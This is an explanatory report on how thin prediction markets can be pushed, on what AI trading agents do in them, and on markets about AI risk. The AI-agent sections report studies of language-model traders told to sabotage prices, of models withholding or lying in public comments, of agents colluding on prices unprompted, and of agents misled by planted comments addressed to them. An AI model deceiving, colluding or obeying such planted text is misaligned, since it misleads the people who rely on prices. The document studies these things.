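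Correcting a push may also have become more expensive on Polymarket, which phased in fees for traders who accept standing offers from January to March 2026. Qin and Yang estimate that the gap between the middle price and the price such a trader gets then grew by about 0.8 cents a share. Someone who reverses a push from 50% to 55% expects to gain about 2.5 cents a share, so the wider gap would take about a third of that gain, not counting the fee itself. They regard the estimate as a rough guide to size because their calculated margin of error is implausibly small.

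### Who moves prices in the right direction

The best evidence from an automated market maker comes from Almanis, a forecasting site that used Hanson's LMSR. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) analysed 152 of its markets on politics, economics, health and technology between December 2015 and May 2017. Six of the nine researchers worked for Dysrupt Labs, which ran the site. Traders shared about $105,000 in prizes according to how much they increased their points.

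Each trader started with 1,000 points, and b was 150. Every market was thin because the sponsor could lose at most 104 points on a Yes/No question, and any one trader had enough points to push the price from 50% to 99.9%.

Bossaerts and colleagues couldn't observe what traders knew, so they looked at how they traded. If a trader buys until the price reaches 70% and then stops, she probably thinks 70% is right. If she buys again when the price falls to 55%, or sells when it rises to 80%, she is pushing the price back toward her estimate. The researchers called a trader price-sensitive in a market if she did this consistently enough to pass a statistical test. On average, about three traders per market passed, or 7% of those taking part.

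Price-sensitive traders made prices more accurate. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a price from a market that resolved Yes was higher than one from a market that resolved No. Price-sensitive traders' trades raised that chance by nearly four percentage points, whether the market had few traders or many. Everyone else's trades had no clear effect in markets with up to 33 traders, lowered it by one point in markets with 34 to 60, and by two points in larger ones. So in larger markets, price-sensitive traders had to make up for more people who made the price worse.

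A third of the markets had at most one price-sensitive trader, and their prices forecast outcomes less accurately than prices in the other markets. That suggests a thin market's accuracy depends heavily on whether two or three particular people trade in it. But the test can detect someone who knows the answer only if the price is wrong often enough for her to trade repeatedly. Bossaerts and colleagues found the opposite in four sets of markets on whether scientific experiments would replicate, where markets with more price-sensitive traders were less accurate. They attribute this to prices in the other markets already being so accurate that there was little to correct.

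A manipulator who keeps returning the price to his target would pass the same test, because it detects persistence. Only the later comparison with outcomes showed that persistent traders on Almanis were usually right, and no trader there is known to have had a reason to mislead. Platforms also can't rely on a list of reliable traders, because the trader who passed the test most often did so in 64 markets and failed it in 42 others.

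Polymarket also seems to depend on a minority of traders for accurate prices. The Jerusalem Post reports that Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied 1.72 million accounts and found that roughly 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement towards correct prices. A companion paper suggests that this minority can do well on specialised questions. According to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of outcomes the day before companies announced their earnings, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts.

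The informed minority and the people making the largest trades overlap only slightly. Qin and Yang looked at the first large trades in each market, counting a trade as large if it was at least $100 and in the market's top tenth by size. These trades were on the winning side 52.3% of the time, against 50.2% for all trades. This measure ignores the price paid, so a trader who buys at 20 cents and wins 30% of the time makes a lot of money but counts as usually wrong. Runs of large trades in the same direction did no better than ordinary trades.

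On Kalshi, prices in larger political trades were less accurate. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* compared prices with outcomes for trades of different sizes and found that political prices were generally too close to 50%. The error was much greater for trades of more than 100 contracts than for trades of one. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a price of 70 cents meant a true chance of about 81% for the larger trades and 73% for the single ones. The pattern doesn't appear in sports, and on Polymarket it could be due to chance. A trade of 100 contracts costs less than $100, so these results mostly concern ordinary bettors with a little more money and don't show that whales make prices worse. But they also give no reason to trust a price more because somebody bet more on it.

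### Do thin markets forecast worse?

*The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* notes that, in theory, a small market may do better than a large one because it has fewer traders who buy and sell for no good reason. It may also do worse, because without such traders, informed ones earn too little to bother trading, and because the relevant knowledge may be scattered among people who never trade.

Crane and Strumpf compared Kalshi's 2024 election prices with forecasts built from polls. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better. Some contests are easier to forecast than others, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

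| Contests | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's score | Range of the poll-based models |
|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.241 to 0.252 |
| 56 state and district presidential contests | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.046 to 0.053 |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 to 0.108 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

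Kalshi beat the models except where little money was at stake. The 24 House district markets drew an average of about $9,800 each, similar in size to the great majority of the 2026 markets. Kalshi did better than FiveThirtyEight, the only model with district forecasts, in just four of them. Betting one contract a day on FiveThirtyEight's side would have made 58 cents for every dollar staked, before fees. Nobody took enough of that profit to remove it, which suggests that few people were watching these markets.

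The evidence is still limited. Kalshi opened the district contracts only six days before the election, and all 24 results came from the same national vote, so one unexpected swing could have made many forecasts wrong at once. Crane and Strumpf say the sample can't separate the effect of a thin market from that of a bad week. The national result, at the other end of the table, is a single event, which Trump won after the markets had favored him.

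Qin and Yang found an apparently opposite pattern among 1,019 resolved Polymarket markets, where those with a wider gap between buying and selling prices had smaller forecast errors. An extra cent was associated with a Brier score about 0.04 lower, which is a large difference. They suggest that costly, specialised markets put off casual bettors and leave the price to experts, but they had no data on who the experts were. A market with a wide gap can also still be deep, for example with a gap of three cents and $50,000 in orders on each side.

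Both findings make sense if accuracy in a small market depends on who trades in it. A few specialists can price an obscure question well, as the traders on Almanis often did. The price of a new contract that no specialist has looked at may be almost useless as a forecast, and readers can't tell the two cases apart from the displayed percentage.

### Why volume is a poor guide to depth

How far a trade moves the price depends on the offers standing at that moment, but people usually judge whether a market is thin by its trading volume, because platforms display it. Most trading also happens late. On Kalshi in 2024, 63% of the money in the election markets arrived in the last five days, and by mid-August traders had bet only 8% of what they would eventually bet on congressional races. A market with a large final volume may therefore have been easy to move for months, including when its forecast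 was most useful.

Polymarket also counts both sides of each trade in its reported volume, while Kalshi counts only one, so the Collective had to recalculate the figures before comparing them. For the first version of Polymarket's exchange, Qin and Yang reduced the total volume from $61 billion to $29 billion by removing records created only because the platform routed orders through its own addresses.

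Wash trading inflates the total further. Dubach counted trades in which the same wallet was on both sides, or in which two wallets traded and then swapped roles within about four minutes. Such trades made up about 1% of the median market and 22% of the worst. These are minimum figures because the count misses anyone trading in a loop of three wallets. Qin and Yang looked for loops of up to five steps and found almost none in the typical market, but they haven't checked their method against known cases. Other researchers have estimated the share at 25% to 70% on some unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges. On this evidence, wash trading badly distorts a few Polymarket markets but barely affects most.

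An automated market maker allows a similar trick that also moves the price. Some people on Almanis opened several accounts to pass points to a single one and win a larger prize. With an LMSR, the simplest way to do this is to push the price to a wrong level with one account and push it back with the favoured account, which expects to gain what the first expects to lose. Each round adds to the volume and leaves the depth unchanged. The site's staff excluded these people case by case after checking which accounts repeatedly traded one after the other.

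Honest volume is only a modest guide to depth. Dubach compared 313 markets and found that those with ten times the volume had only about 2.6 times the depth, after adjusting for subject, price, time to closing and market age. Together, those factors left 43% of the variation in depth unexplained. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) chose basketball games because they are heavily traded, and found that even there, shallow order books limited how much traders could make from riskless price differences. Shallow books also limit how much a trader can make by correcting a price that someone has pushed.

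The offers can also disappear. 1% of the wallets that post offers account for 84% of the volume on that side, so a few firms withdrawing at once could empty many order books without changing any market's reported volume. Firms have good reason to withdraw just before an announcement, and the schemes that pay them to post offers barely penalise short absences.

Ibrahim and Zaki would like news stories that quote odds to give the platform, the contract's wording, the time, the recent volume and whether unusually one-sided trading had just moved the price. The cost of moving the price by five points would be more useful than the volume. Anyone can calculate it from a Polymarket or Kalshi order book. A typical figure for the past day would be harder to fake than a single reading, because anyone trying to make the market look deep would have to leave real offers standing all day.

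## AI trading agents as correctors and as manipulators

Small pushes to a price often last because undoing them pays too little to be worth a trader's time. An AI trading agent is a program in which a language model reads a question, estimates the probability and places bets. It costs little to run, so it could make small errors worth correcting. Manipulators can run these agents too. If many people run agents built on the same model, the agents may all make the same mistake at once, which would move the price as one large trader would.

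### How much a cheap agent lowers the reward needed

Reversing a push from 50% to 55% in an LMSR earns about 0.5% of b on average. For that to pay a person $50 for an hour's work, b must be about 10,000. If an agent can read a question and estimate its probability for 10 cents, a b of 20 is enough, and the sponsor's maximum loss falls from about $6,900 to $14.

That assumes the agent already knows which market to look at. If it has to check 50 markets to find one push, each push it finds must earn $5 to cover the checks, so b has to be about 1,000. An operator can avoid most of those checks by calling the language model only when a price jumps, but a manipulator who moves the price a little each day wouldn't trigger a check.

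AI agents that are cheap to run still face the obstacles that deter people from trading. An agent whose estimate is off by five points can't tell whether the trade is worth making, and its stake stays tied up until the question settles.

If a sponsor cut b to 20 because agents were watching the market, moving the price from 50% to 55% would cost only $2.10. Whenever the agents were switched off or wrong, the market would lack the depth that once slowed manipulators down.

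### The bots already trading

Manifold lets programs trade and charges them 0.25 mana per bet, according to its 2024 documentation for programmers. By the constant-product formula, that fee would cancel the expected gain from reversing a five-point push only in a pool as small as about 50 shares of each kind. Fees therefore don't explain Rasooly and Rozzi's finding that three-quarters of the average push remained after a week on Manifold, where bots did much of the trading.

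The bots' methods may explain it better. *bot guide simple* (2024), a guide for programmers written during that experiment, lists the main ones. Botlab bets against new users and users who have lost money, Yuna uses odds from sports bookmakers, and Ithaca copies other people's trades. Many others look for related questions whose prices are inconsistent. None of these methods involves working out how likely an event is. Botlab might have bet against a push from a new account, but probably not against one from an account with a good record. A bot that copies trades could have made the push larger.

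On Polymarket, automated trading is concentrated in markets that are about to settle. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) counts a wallet as machine-run if, in at least one month, it typically waited less than a minute between orders and placed orders in every hour of at least one day. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, found 12,685 such wallets between September 2025 and August 2026. They made up 0.5% of all wallets but placed 63% of trades and accounted for 28% of the money traded. Their share of the money was 55% in trades made less than 15 minutes before settlement and 16% in trades made more than a week before.

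These figures depend heavily on how bots are defined. According to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, Bloomberg attributed 75% of Polymarket's volume to bots, which it put at 5% of wallets. Bitquery's test also misses slow agents, since a program that checks a question once an hour looks like a person. Slow agents are the most likely to correct the price of a question that settles next year.

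Fast bots didn't do especially well at picking the right side. Bitquery calculated that machine-run wallets lost $473,000 on their trades before fees in markets that opened and settled within nine days in August 2026. About 34% of them finished ahead after fees, compared with 38% of the other wallets. Traders who profited mainly by correcting other people's errors should have done better.

Some bots reliably correct one kind of pricing error. When a question has several possible answers, their prices should add up to 1, and a trader can make a risk-free profit when they don't. DL News reported that an August 2025 study found traders had made almost $40 million on Polymarket this way in a year. The three busiest wallets made $4.2 million from more than 10,200 bets.

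This kind of trading removes only part of a push. Suppose three candidates are priced at 40%, 35% and 25%, and someone pushes the first to 45%. The prices now add up to 105%, so a bot buys No on all three. If the three markets are equally deep, each price falls by about 1.7 points. The first candidate is then at 43.3%, so two-thirds of the push remains, and the two rivals are priced too low. On a single Yes/No question, the two prices still add up to 100% after a push, so these bots have no reason to trade.

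Agents that read a question and form their own view are newer. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes Polystrat, which trades on Polymarket around the clock for its owner. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gives language models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, along with research tools and a place to keep notes between trades. However, *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) looked at ten cryptocurrency investment projects and found that the vast majority of their "agents" did not trade autonomously.

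An AI agent that is cheap to run can still lose more money in trading than it costs to run. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed the order books of four Kalshi events from January 2026, on Bitcoin, New York's weather and two American football games. An agent running gpt-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, lost 2.8% of its money. A program that occasionally placed small bets at random lost only 0.1%, mainly because it traded so little. A simple rule that bought after sharp falls and sold after sharp rises gained 1.7%, nearly all of it on Bitcoin. Four events are too few to rank these methods.

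### Three language models against an automated market maker

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tests in a laboratory market how well AI traders can infer what others know from price movements, which they would need to do to tell manipulation from news. Galanis put three language models into an LMSR market with b = 100 and gave each £1,000. That was enough for one trader to move the price from 50% to above 99.99%, so a lack of money couldn't explain a wrong price.

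Traders bet on whether a company's profits would exceed a million. The answer depended on three facts, each with an even chance of being true, such as whether sales in one country had exceeded a million. Galanis built four versions of the market, and in each the traders' combined information was enough to settle the question. All four meet Ostrovsky's condition, so fully rational traders should eventually bring the price to the right answer.

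| Version | What each trader learned | When Yes pays | Right answer | Typical final price of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two facts are true | Yes | Nearly 1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | No | Nearly 1 |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | Yes | 0.73 |
| Very hard | The other two traders' facts | Exactly two are true | No | 0.50 |

In the easy version, the first trader learns that its fact is true and moves the price to 75%. The second trader can infer this from the price, combine it with its own fact and move the price straight to 100%.

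The very hard version is an old logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own. All three facts are true, so each trader sees two true facts and can't tell whether the one hidden from it makes the answer No. The first trader therefore sets the price at 50%. This shows that it saw at least one true fact, since otherwise it would have known the answer was No. The second trader also stays at 50%, which shows that the fact hidden from the third trader is true, since if it were false the second trader would have known the answer. The third trader can now work out that all three facts are true, so the price should fall to zero, but in Galanis's markets it typically stayed at 50%.

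Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026, using eight models that ranged in age from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025. Each market lasted three, six or nine turns. Letting the traders post comments, telling them to plan ahead or giving them more turns had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

#### The starting price as a stand-in for a push

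The market opened at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the correct price was always 0 or 1. Galanis found no effect of the opening price on average accuracy, but the study's power calculation shows that it couldn't have detected one.

The opening price did matter in the very hard version, where markets that opened closer to the right answer unexpectedly tended to end with larger errors, mainly in the worst fifth of markets. The result is significant at the 5% level for those markets, but only at the 10% level for the average. It could be chance, because the analysis tested many combinations.

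An opening price is also an easier test for traders than a push during trading, because everyone knows that the market maker setting it has no information, and the first trader can overrule it. A push during trading looks like a move by somebody who knows something. In the hard version, the first trader moves the price to 25% if its fact is true and to zero if it is false. If someone then spent about 320 units pushing the price from 25% to 1%, a next trader that looked only at the price would have good reason to conclude that the answer was No. Galanis didn't test this kind of push.

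#### The April 2026 rerun

Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with 576 markets and three of the strongest models then available: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a market is right if its final price was within ten points of the right answer, and wrong if it was within ten points of the wrong answer.

| Outcome | All January teams | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
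|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, right | 68.5% | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium, right | 69.3% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Very hard, right | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Very hard, wrong | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Very hard, between 40% and 60% | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |

In the hard version, the April teams were right in 51% of markets, and the four strongest January teams in 44%. The newer models did better wherever the reasoning was fairly short. In the very hard version, they mostly avoided confident mistakes by staying near 50%. Stronger models have come out since April, so the result doesn't establish a lasting limit.

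Staying near 50% did little damage here because each fact had an even chance of being true. On a real question whose right price is 3%, an unsure agent that drifted towards 50% would push the price away from the truth.

Cheap agents may lose money when they correct prices. In January the average trader lost £46, and only Gemini 3 Flash made money on average. Traders earned more when their own model had a higher benchmark score and less when the models around them did, so a cheap agent's corrections may mostly enrich the owners of better agents. Those corrections can still improve the forecast, as long as somebody keeps paying for the agents that lose money.

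### Ten copies of one model

Adding traders helps a market partly because their mistakes differ and cancel out. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model released in 2024. Each copy started with $100 and traded in an LMSR with b = 100. The copies bet on which of two answers to a question was correct, and carried their winnings or losses through 50 questions.

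The copies tended to be wrong about the same questions. The correlation between two copies' errors, ρ, was 0.696, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters who would be as informative as N correlated ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten copies, that is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.696), or about 1.4. Adding copies hardly helps, because the formula can never give more than 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. Begin and colleagues tried markets of 5 to 40 copies, and accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, compared with 70% for one copy answering alone.

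The correlation between agents' errors makes many small traders behave like one large one. Suppose forty people each put $100 into a market through agents running the same model, and other traders hold $6,000 and are right on average. The agents have 40% of the money. Under the rule from Smart and colleagues, a price error equals a trader's share of the money times that trader's own error. If each agent's estimate is typically off by ten points, independent errors would mostly cancel out and move the price by about 0.6 points, while errors with a correlation of 0.696 would move it by about 3.4 points. This could happen without anyone intending it or knowing that the others were using the same model. Galanis notes that the share-trading platform Robinhood has let customers connect their own AI agents to their accounts since May 2026.

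Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer. In the Tülu 3 family of models, for which each stage is public, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times larger. The larger model also became more accurate, so developers have little reason to skip the step.

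The exact numbers probably don't carry over to live markets. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so models are especially likely to share errors on it. The agents also couldn't look anything up. The correlation was measured on whether answers were right or wrong, and my worked example assumes it also holds for probability estimates.

Using different models helps only up to a point. Across four model families, Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each trading decision that responded to the gap between price and value. What remained was more alike among more capable models, and two models from the same company were not significantly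 more alike than two from different ones. Averaging any number of these models could remove only about half of the unexplained variation, so they too are equivalent to about two independent traders.

### Agents that all read the same thing

Ross and colleagues then let language models trade a single asset whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The other traders bought and sold at random. The models received the price and a noisy estimate of the true value. Each simulation used Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of which dates from early 2026.

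For all three models, the price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. When every trader was a language model, the average error was 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. The models that traded more heavily on a given price gap had smaller errors. Sonnet scored highest on general benchmarks but traded the most cautiously.

These agents' task was easier than correcting a prediction market, because the simulation showed them roughly what the asset was worth. The students who quickly corrected the price of oil had a similar advantage, since anyone could look that price up.

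In the simulation, the price moves each round by a market depth parameter, δ, times the average net purchase per trader. Ross and colleagues report no comparison of thin and deep markets, but this formula suggests that thinner markets would correct faster up to a point and then become unstable. Gemini bought about 1.5 shares for every point of gap, so if every trader used it, the price would close a fraction 1.5δ of the gap each round. In a deep market with δ = 0.1, that is 15% a round. In a thinner market with δ = 1, the traders would overshoot by half the gap, and above about δ = 1.3 the swings would grow each round. The overshooting happens because all the copies of Gemini react to the same gap at once. On an LMSR, traders act one after another and each sees a price that already includes the last trade, so overshooting should be less of a problem.

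False information reversed the benefit. In a second set of simulations, every agent read eight comments each round saying that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high and that the agent should trade on a lower one. The price error grew with the share of language models. When all the traders were language models, the error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's trades moved the price towards the true value, compared with 100% for all three models when they read ordinary mixed commentary.

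This is an extreme case, since every comment agreed, every agent saw them all, and the comments included instructions for the agents. An agent that searches the web would usually find other sources. But the method costs a manipulator very little. Someone who gets a widely used model to rate an event as likely puts all the money its users have staked behind that forecast, without staking any of his own. The fake polls on the Los Angeles mayor's race, which reached a newspaper, worked on the same principle.

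Agents may also follow a rising price. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which six language models forecast the price of an asset worth 60, and higher forecasts raised the actual price. They tested 15 models, up to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash from 2025. Some models kept the price near 60, while others drove it above 300. When different models traded together, the same set-up could produce either a stable price or a bubble.

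In these mixed markets, more advanced models that priced the asset sensibly among themselves often began to follow the trend when they traded with trend-followers. Gemini 3 Flash earned more by doing so, and the price swung more widely as a result. Prediction markets limit this because the question eventually settles, but if settlement is two years away, an agent that plans to sell next week could still do better by joining a push on the price than by betting against it.

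### Agents that mislead

None of these experiments paid an AI trader to mislead people who relied on the price, as Deck's and Choo's experiments paid human traders to do. The closest is a test in which Begin and colleagues told some of the ten copies of Llama to bet against the truth. Random guessing would have been 50% accurate in that test.

| Copies told to bet against the truth | Accuracy of the market | Accuracy when the copies debated instead |
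|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 of 10 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 of 10 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 of 10 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

The market did worse than a debate when most copies were honest and better when few were. Two features of the set-up probably held the saboteurs back. An agent has to know the truth to bet against it, and this model was wrong about 30% of the time. Saboteurs who did bet on the wrong answer also lost money, and they carried the losses into the next question. A manipulator with outside money could keep topping up his agents' accounts.

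Begin and colleagues also gave the saboteurs a rule to skip any bet where the market already strongly favoured the right answer. With eight saboteurs out of ten, accuracy rose from 55% to 77%, because the saboteurs skipped about 45% of their trades. This result applies to manipulators who give up once moving the price becomes expensive, but someone with a large side bet has no reason to do so.

Language models also hide information without being told to. In Galanis's markets, traders who could post public comments wrote about 40 words in public and 84 in private notes, and often left their fact out of the public comments. A language model that judged the comments found more withholding and lying in the harder markets. The traders timed this poorly. They were more truthful in turns 3, 6 and 9 even when the market ran for nine turns, as if it might end at any of them. The first two traders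 didn't become more open on their own last turn, when they had nothing to lose by being honest.

Learning programs can jointly make a price less informative without communicating. Aldridge describes 2025 work by the economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji, who simulated informed traders that learned by trial and error. The traders learned to react too weakly to what they knew, which kept their profits above the competitive level and left less information in the price. Dou and colleagues found that in some markets, each trader held back because trading more aggressively would have led the others to do the same. In others, the traders had all learned the same bad habit of trading too little, even where prices were otherwise efficient.

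AI trading agents that each hold back, without agreeing to, would be weak correctors. After a manipulator pushes the price from 50% to 55%, they might bring it back only to 53%. An agent that expects the manipulator to keep pushing might even gain by waiting, provided nobody else corrects the price first, because reversing a push to 60% earns about four times as much as reversing one to 55%.

Language models also collude. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews experiments in which GPT-4 agents setting prices for competing firms soon charged more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to cooperate. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers in a simulated market, where buyers and sellers both post offers, colluded much more when they could message each other and less under regulatory oversight. The agents' written reasoning doesn't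 reliably reveal collusion. In one experiment covered by the review, the model whose reasoning best matched its actions still kept prices above the competitive level.

A trading program could also influence other traders directly. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a program trained to make trading profits could use a language model to influence the people or programs it traded with. On a platform with comments, one operator could use such a program both to push a price and to post arguments for it.

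An AI agent mostly saves labour for someone who pushes prices with money alone. Rasooly and Rozzi suspected that a real manipulator would push again whenever the price moved back, and an agent can do that at any hour for months. Using an agent doesn't change the cost of each push or how much money opposing agents must tie up to reverse it.

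## Questions about AI risk as thin markets

People bet heavily on AI questions that will be settled soon. In June 2026, according to Struct, a site that republishes Polymarket's trading data, a contract on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of the month had drawn $1.82 million. A contract on whether OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human abilities in all areas) by the end of the year had drawn $78,000. Markets on AI catastrophe are smaller still, and almost all of them are on Manifold, which uses play money.

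The table shows six AI questions. Its last column estimates what it would cost to raise the displayed chance by five percentage points.

| Question | Date | Chance shown | Traders | Traded so far | Pool or order book | Cost of a five-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI safety law before 2027 (Polymarket) | June 2026 | 9% | 597 | $96,465 | $13,492 | $400 to $3,500 |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 (Polymarket) | June 2026 | | 504 | $78,000 | $9,139 | $250 to $2,400 |
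| Typical AI expert will put "extremely bad" outcomes above 5% in the next survey (Manifold) | May 2026 | 69% | 49 | 3,300 mana | 1,000 mana | 190 mana |
| AI risk estimate that experts in 2100 will call correct for 2023 (Manifold) | undated | 38% | 17 | 388 mana | 1,000 mana | 85 mana |
| Year by which a rogue AI kills a million people (Manifold) | undated | 3% by 2030 | 8 | 338 mana | 1,000 mana, shared by eight answers | |
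| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Manifold) | undated | 5% | 1,105 | 7.3 million mana | | |

The Polymarket estimates are wide because the total value of the offers doesn't show their prices. A push on the safety-law contract costs about $3,500 if half the money is in offers to sell, within ten cents of the best price and distributed in the pattern Dubach found. It costs about $400 if the offers are spread evenly over all prices. The Manifold estimates follow from its pricing formula and ignore any offers users have posted. When Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment there, 190 mana was worth $1.90 to a charity.

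The displayed percentages don't show how few people produced them. The prices in Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* add up to a 78% chance that this will happen by 2100, but only eight people have traded in it. A bigger subsidy doesn't necessarily attract more traders. A Manifold question about scenarios in which AI might reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people has a pool of about 4,000 mana, four times as large as most of the others, but only two traders.

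### How the price of a safety law fell by half

The safety-law contract is one of the busier markets on this list, but its price has moved a long way on very little trading. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, a page that tracks the contract, showed a price of 27% on 25 April 2026, up ten points in a week, with no trades in the previous 24 hours. In mid-May, Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* showed 28% and $98,173 of trading since the market opened. By 30 May the price was 13% and the total was around $99,000, according to Miller (2026), *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*. ClearMarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* showed 9% four days later.

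So the price halved while people traded roughly $1,000. Nobody has alleged that anyone pushed it down deliberately, and the lower price may well have been the better forecast. Traders can also move a displayed price without trading, by withdrawing their offers and posting new ones. But a reader can't tell a considered change of opinion from one person filling a few offers. On another day in May the price fell seven points, and Orrery's *The market moved* showed $151.51 of volume beside the drop, with the explanation that traders "may be reading new information".

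This contract can at least be compared with outside estimates. Kalshi lists a very similar contract, which Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* showed at 32% in March. On Metaculus, 820 forecasters gave a 21% chance in the summer, but their question also counts executive orders, so that estimate should be higher than one for laws alone.

As worded, both contracts pay out even if a law only bars AI from certain uses, such as dealing with customers. A trader who expects a narrow consumer law has good reason to buy Yes, so someone who reads the price as the chance of strict rules on powerful AI would be misled even without manipulation.

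### Tripling a 2% risk

For many questions about AI disasters, an accurate price would be a few percent, and trying to move the price works differently at that level than near 50%. The figures below come from the LMSR formula with b = 100 and assume that the starting price is the correct probability.

| Push | Pusher pays | Pusher's expected loss | Corrective trader pays | Her expected return on that stake |
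|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 10.5 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 2% to 7% | 5.2 | 2.6 | 125.3 | 2% |
| 2% to 20% | 20.3 | 15.3 | 230.3 | 7% |

Moving the price from 2% to 7% takes half the outlay of moving it from 50% to 55%, and it more than triples the displayed risk. The trader can expect to lose about half of the outlay, compared with a twentieth for the move from 50% to 55%. That would deter someone trading for profit, but 2.6 units is a trivial amount to spend for a headline about a tripled risk.

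The person who corrects him must buy 130.5 No shares at an average of 96 cents each, which ties up 24 times as much money as he did. Near 50% the two stakes are almost equal. A trader pushing up the price of a low-probability question can therefore outspend everyone else on an ordinary budget, even if he isn't richer than they are.

For the same reason, campaigners who want a risk to look alarming need far less money up front than a company that wants it to look negligible. Someone who wants to make a 7% risk look like 2% has to pay the 125.3 units himself.

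Manifold's weighted formula can make it even cheaper to push up the price of a small risk. If a question opens at 2% with a pool of 1,000 mana, raising it to 7% costs about 26 mana. If it opened at 50% with the same pool and traders then brought it down to 2%, the same increase costs about 131 mana, five times as much, even though the price and subsidy are the same.

### Why it doesn't pay to correct a distant question

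If money in a bank earns 4% a year, a trade with an expected return of 2% earns more than the bank would only when the question settles within about six months.

The effect grows quickly with the time to settlement. A trader who is sure the right probability is 2%, and who can earn 4% a year elsewhere, has no reason to buy No on a question that settles in a year unless Yes is above 5.8%. The threshold is about 13% at three years and 34% at ten. Anyone can push the price up to those levels without giving her a reason to bet against them. Rasooly and Rozzi's field experiment on Manifold did not directly test such cases, because it only used questions due to settle by the end of 2025.

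Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, calls this the long-horizon problem and traces the theory to a 2012 paper by the economist Werner Antweiler. Antweiler showed that the problem pulls prices towards 50% even without manipulation. At a price near 20%, underpricing by two cents gives a Yes buyer a return of 11%, while overpricing by two cents gives a No buyer only 2.5%. People who think a small risk is underpriced therefore find it worth trading sooner than people who think it is overpriced. In 2013, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found the same pattern in 1,787 markets on the Irish exchange Intrade. Prices were fairly accurate close to settlement, but unlikely events were overpriced when settlement was far away.

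The market price of a small AI risk on a distant question would therefore probably be too high even if everyone traded honestly. Anyone who pushes the price up adds to an error that traders already have little reason to fix.

Corrective traders also have no reliable benchmark for the price. A trader who sees an AI-catastrophe question jump from 2% to 7% can look up surveys and other people's forecasts, but no such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check which of those forecasters were right in the past. If the trader thinks 7% is defensible, she won't trade to bring the price back down.

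### Bets that nobody can collect

Extinction questions have a further problem, because if humanity dies out, the people who bet on Yes can't spend their winnings. Someone who bets only for money should therefore ignore that outcome and treat a No share as always paying 1, whether she thinks the risk is 0.1% or 50%. If the question closes in three years and she can earn 4% a year elsewhere, she buys No when Yes is above 11% and otherwise does nothing. A price of 5% is then compatible with almost any opinion about the risk.

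Accrue's *Manifold Markets* lists whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030 among the platform's most traded questions. A forum user writing as Scrooge McDuck argued that markets like this one "trade more like opinion polls", because Yes can't pay out and even No holders could earn more on other questions. Buyers of Yes are presumably stating a view, or hoping to sell at a higher price before the end of 2029.

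Some of these prices are inconsistent with each other. On Manifold, a commenter noticed that extinction from any cause had a lower price than extinction caused by AI, even though the first includes the second. Someone could buy Yes on the first and No on the second for less than 1 in total, and collect 1 unless humanity went extinct. The profit would be a few percent, paid in 2030.

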